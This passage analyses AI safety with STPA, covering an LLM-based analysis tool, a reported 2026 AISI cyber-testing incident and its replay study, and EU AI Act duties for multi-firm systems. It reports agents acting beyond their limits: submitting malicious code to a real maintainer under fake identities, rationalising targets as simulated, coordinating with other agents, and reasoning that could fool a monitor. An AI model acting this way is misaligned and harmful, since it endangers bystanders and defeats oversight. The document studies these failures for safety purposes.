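STPA is slow, and engineers have started to use language models to draft the analyses. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, point out that these tools can be dangerous too. For example, a tool may cite a nonexistent safety standard, and an engineer may rely on it. The researchers built such a tool and applied STPA to it.

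The language model writes the losses, hazards and control structure freely. The software then creates a box for each combination of a command and one of the four types of unsafe control action. The model has to fill in every box or explain why the box does not apply, so it cannot skip any. But if the model leaves a controller out of the control structure, the software creates no boxes for that controller.

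Tetteh and colleagues analysed their tool as a system whose controllers included the language model, the automatic checks on the model's output and the engineer who can override those checks. The hazards included an unlogged call to the model, a report sent with unresolved errors, and an analysis steered by a tampered description of the system. They derived eight rules for the software around the model, to go with 21 for the analysis that the model writes. One of the eight stops the software from producing a PDF or sending an email while errors remain, unless the engineer writes down a reason.

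They also found an interface fault. As a check, the tool compares analyses by two different models. It originally matched items by their identifiers, and it reported 100 percent disagreement because the models had used different names for the same controllers. Two missile contractors would have had the same problem if they had given different names to a shared connector. The tool now compares the words in each item, but it still misses many paraphrases. Comparing items by meaning gave a match rate 43 to 61 percentage points higher.

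The 21 rules for the analysis raised the tool's average safety score on 20 adversarial prompts from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. When the tool analysed its own design, two strong models together recovered all eight machinery rules and 18 of the 21 analysis rules. A weaker pair recovered only three machinery rules and 12 analysis rules, so the quality of the analysis depends heavily on the model.

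The recovery figures are less impressive than they look because a program counted a rule as recovered if certain phrases appeared in the text. Its verdicts agreed only modestly with a language model acting as judge (a kappa of 0.39). The count of machinery rules was also highest when the tool's instructions contained no rules, so a high count is not evidence that the rules are working. Tetteh and colleagues report this, along with an earlier result that disappeared when they repeated the experiment. None of these figures measures how many real hazards the tool finds. They support using a language model to fill in the boxes while an engineer checks the control structure, but they don't justify trusting the finished analysis.

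### A security test that reached real people

An analyst who focuses on the links between parts can miss a danger that comes mainly from one part. An incident in July 2026 is a good test of how much this matters for AI agents.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing whether AI agents could find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), these came from nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer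 refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they did not break out of a closed environment. It had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the exercise look impossible by permitted means, although agents also misbehaved in runs without this error. No system monitored the runs for such behaviour in real time. AISI found out on 28 July because its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic, and it stopped all the runs within an hour.

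An STPA of the test could have found this hazard in advance. A command to send something to a computer on the internet is unsafe when the computer belongs to somebody outside the exercise. The obvious constraint is to allow downloads from a fixed list of sites and block everything else. An analyst could write this constraint without knowing anything about Mythos 5. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations. It admits it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

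The runs were also less separate than intended, because a public website had become an accidental interface between them. One agent left messages there offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts that it had left behind.

Anthropic's own testing incidents fit the interface explanation better, because the environment gave Claude an internet connection that its instructions ruled out, whereas the connection at AISI was intentional. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January 2026, to the three the company had already disclosed, and traces all four to evaluations by the same outside partner.

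### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) used simulated tools at AISI to replay the July incident and learn how much of it was due to the model. Because the tools were simulated, nothing could reach the real internet.

Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold periodically replaces the history with a summary. The original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and services. This looks like a good explanation for the attack, since a model that reads that its targets are simulated has less reason to leave them alone.

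The investigators replaced the misleading words with neutral ones. They then added clarifications to the summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They did 25 runs at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16. In each run, the model resumed its task from the point where it had been about to submit the code. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the same situation.

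With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its attack rate did not fall. With 16 clarifications, it still attacked in all 25 runs, counting runs in which it only prepared an attack. If the true rate were below about 89 percent, there would be less than a one in twenty chance of seeing this in all 25 runs.

The investigators then added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack. It still did so in three of 25 runs. The instruction made a very large difference, and AISI had given no such instruction in the original test. But a protection that fails 12 percent of the time is not good enough when the possible victim is a stranger. (An instruction in the main prompt might work better than one in a summary.)

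These results suggest that the misleading summary was not the main cause. The summary was an interface fault, but correcting it did not stop the attacks. In STPA's terms, the controller still gave an unsafe command when it had the right information.

Other models had the same problem as Mythos 5. Across ten models, 42 percent of the replayed runs continued the attack. Of the seven models in the main comparison, all but Opus 5.5 did so at least once. In the runs where a model attacked, its reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems only 11 to 57 percent of the time, depending on the model.

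Models also gave poor reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90 percent of answers in the investigators' catalogue, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many real programmers have one. Another was that the dates were in 2026, although those dates were correct. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 such arguments, and all of them supported the conclusion that would let the task continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it arose because training rewarded models for completing tasks, but acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect.

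They also tested eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
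| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

All the models faced the same scenarios, so differences between the models must account for most of a gap as wide as 60 percent to zero. This is the best evidence that part of the hazard came from Mythos 5 itself. The low figures are harder to interpret. Newer Anthropic models were much more likely to recognise that their conduct was being tested than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. The newer models may therefore behave worse in real work than they did here. GPT-5.5's reasons for stopping were mostly practical obstacles, so its figure might be above zero with an easier target. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 percent is also hard to interpret.

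The incident depended on both the setup and the model. Mythos 5 could not have reached the maintainer if the internet had been blocked, and Opus 5.5 might not have attacked in the same setup. AISI (2026) similarly concludes that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves, and that the model's failure to act as intended also contributed. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

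The model's own conduct is better described as a component failure than as an interface fault. This holds even without a complete specification for the model, because no reasonable description of what Anthropic meant to build would include deceiving a stranger. AISI wrote that explicit limits had not clearly been necessary for models with alignment training, so it had assumed restraint that Mythos 5 did not show. That mismatch could be called an interface fault, but this would stretch the term too far, because any bad component would then count as an interface fault with whoever expected it to work.

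The distinction affects the choice of protection. A network block works regardless of the model's reasoning, but a monitor that reads the reasoning depends on the model it is checking. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed one of the company's incidents because the model's reasoning had made the actions look legitimate.

### Is safety a property of a model?

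The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that it makes little sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that persuades someone to open a harmful link. The email may look like any other message about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the web page or attachment, which the model has no access to. To refuse all such requests, a model would also have to refuse to write ordinary emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, where the relevant information is available.

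Leveson said much the same about calling a valve safe without knowing what it connects to, and the example of Maria's calendar supports both arguments. The same request to change an event can be harmless or cause a serious leak, depending on the guest list and the service's settings, so testing the model alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

The usual reply is that a model can make almost any system dangerous. Unlike a valve, a model can pass on knowledge. If it can give expert help with a biological weapon, every product that lets people question it freely has that hazard, and if its developer publishes the model, anyone can run it without safeguards. A harmful tendency can also carry over from one system to another. Mythos 5 attempted attacks in most of its runs across 100 different scenarios, so the cause was not peculiar to one test.

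Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that knowledge and tendencies still need a context to do harm. A would-be poisoner needs materials, and an agent needs a connection to its victim. This is true, but it does not help a company much in deciding whether to release a model if nearly every realistic context is dangerous. The company needs to know whether the model will be dangerous in its customers' systems.

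Experiments can partly settle how much the model and the rest of the system each affect the risk, by changing one while keeping the other the same. In the 100 scenarios, changing the model changed the risk a lot. Changing the system can also have a large effect. For example, one explicit prohibition reduced the number of runs in which Mythos 5 attacked from 25 out of 25 to three.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore holds for judging a model safe, but less well for judging it unsafe. A model that misbehaves across many different systems will probably misbehave in the next one, so it is reasonable to call it unsafe. Good behaviour in many tests is weaker evidence, because the next system may include a tool or setting that none of the tests had.

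### Who does the analysis when several firms supply the parts

Suppose Maria's employer rents the model from a laboratory, buys the scaffold from a software company and gets the mail and calendar tools from a third firm. Anyone analysing her agent's hazards would need answers from all four organisations, including the employer.

| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| How often does the model obey instructions in a stranger's email? | The laboratory |
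| Does the model see the whole event or a shortened version? | The scaffold company |
| What can guests see, and when will that change? | The calendar supplier |
| Which of Maria's notes are confidential? | Her employer |

On Minuteman, the integrating contractor could ask the other firms for missing data at monthly meetings, but an employer that buys a standard product usually has to accept standard terms. The scaffold company is in a better position, because it chooses which models to support, handles every tool call and could enforce the constraint on event calls for thousands of customers. But it cannot know which notes are confidential or what other tools a customer will add. It probably makes most sense for the scaffold company to analyse the combinations it sells, and for the employer to analyse whatever it adds.

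In AISI's test the responsibility was clearer. AISI had assembled the system and chosen the settings, and it accepted that its choices had contributed. But it had not trained the model. In an August statement included in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to evaluate capable agents safely.

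The EU's AI Act creates a role close to that of an integrating contractor. It places most duties for a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, on the system's provider, normally the firm that sells it under its own name. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider and any firm that supplies a model, tool or other component for a high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to meet its legal duties.

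Article 25 also makes another firm the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If Maria's employer began using her agent to decide which job applicants to interview, the employer could become a provider. The original provider would then have to cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

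This is a good basis for a system-level analysis, but it leaves large gaps for agents. An ordinary calendar assistant is probably not high-risk, so Maria's employer would have no right to an agreement. Makers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model, and many of the tools people connect to agents are open-source. An agreement between firms also cannot easily cover a tool a user connects a month later.

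The duty has also been delayed. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in May 2026. The new dates were 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

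Since August 2025, a different article of the Act has required model makers to document a general-purpose model's capabilities and limitations for firms that build on it, with an exception for some open-source models. The scaffold company might learn from this documentation how well the model resists instructions in a stranger's email, but not what the calendar service sends to Maria's guests.
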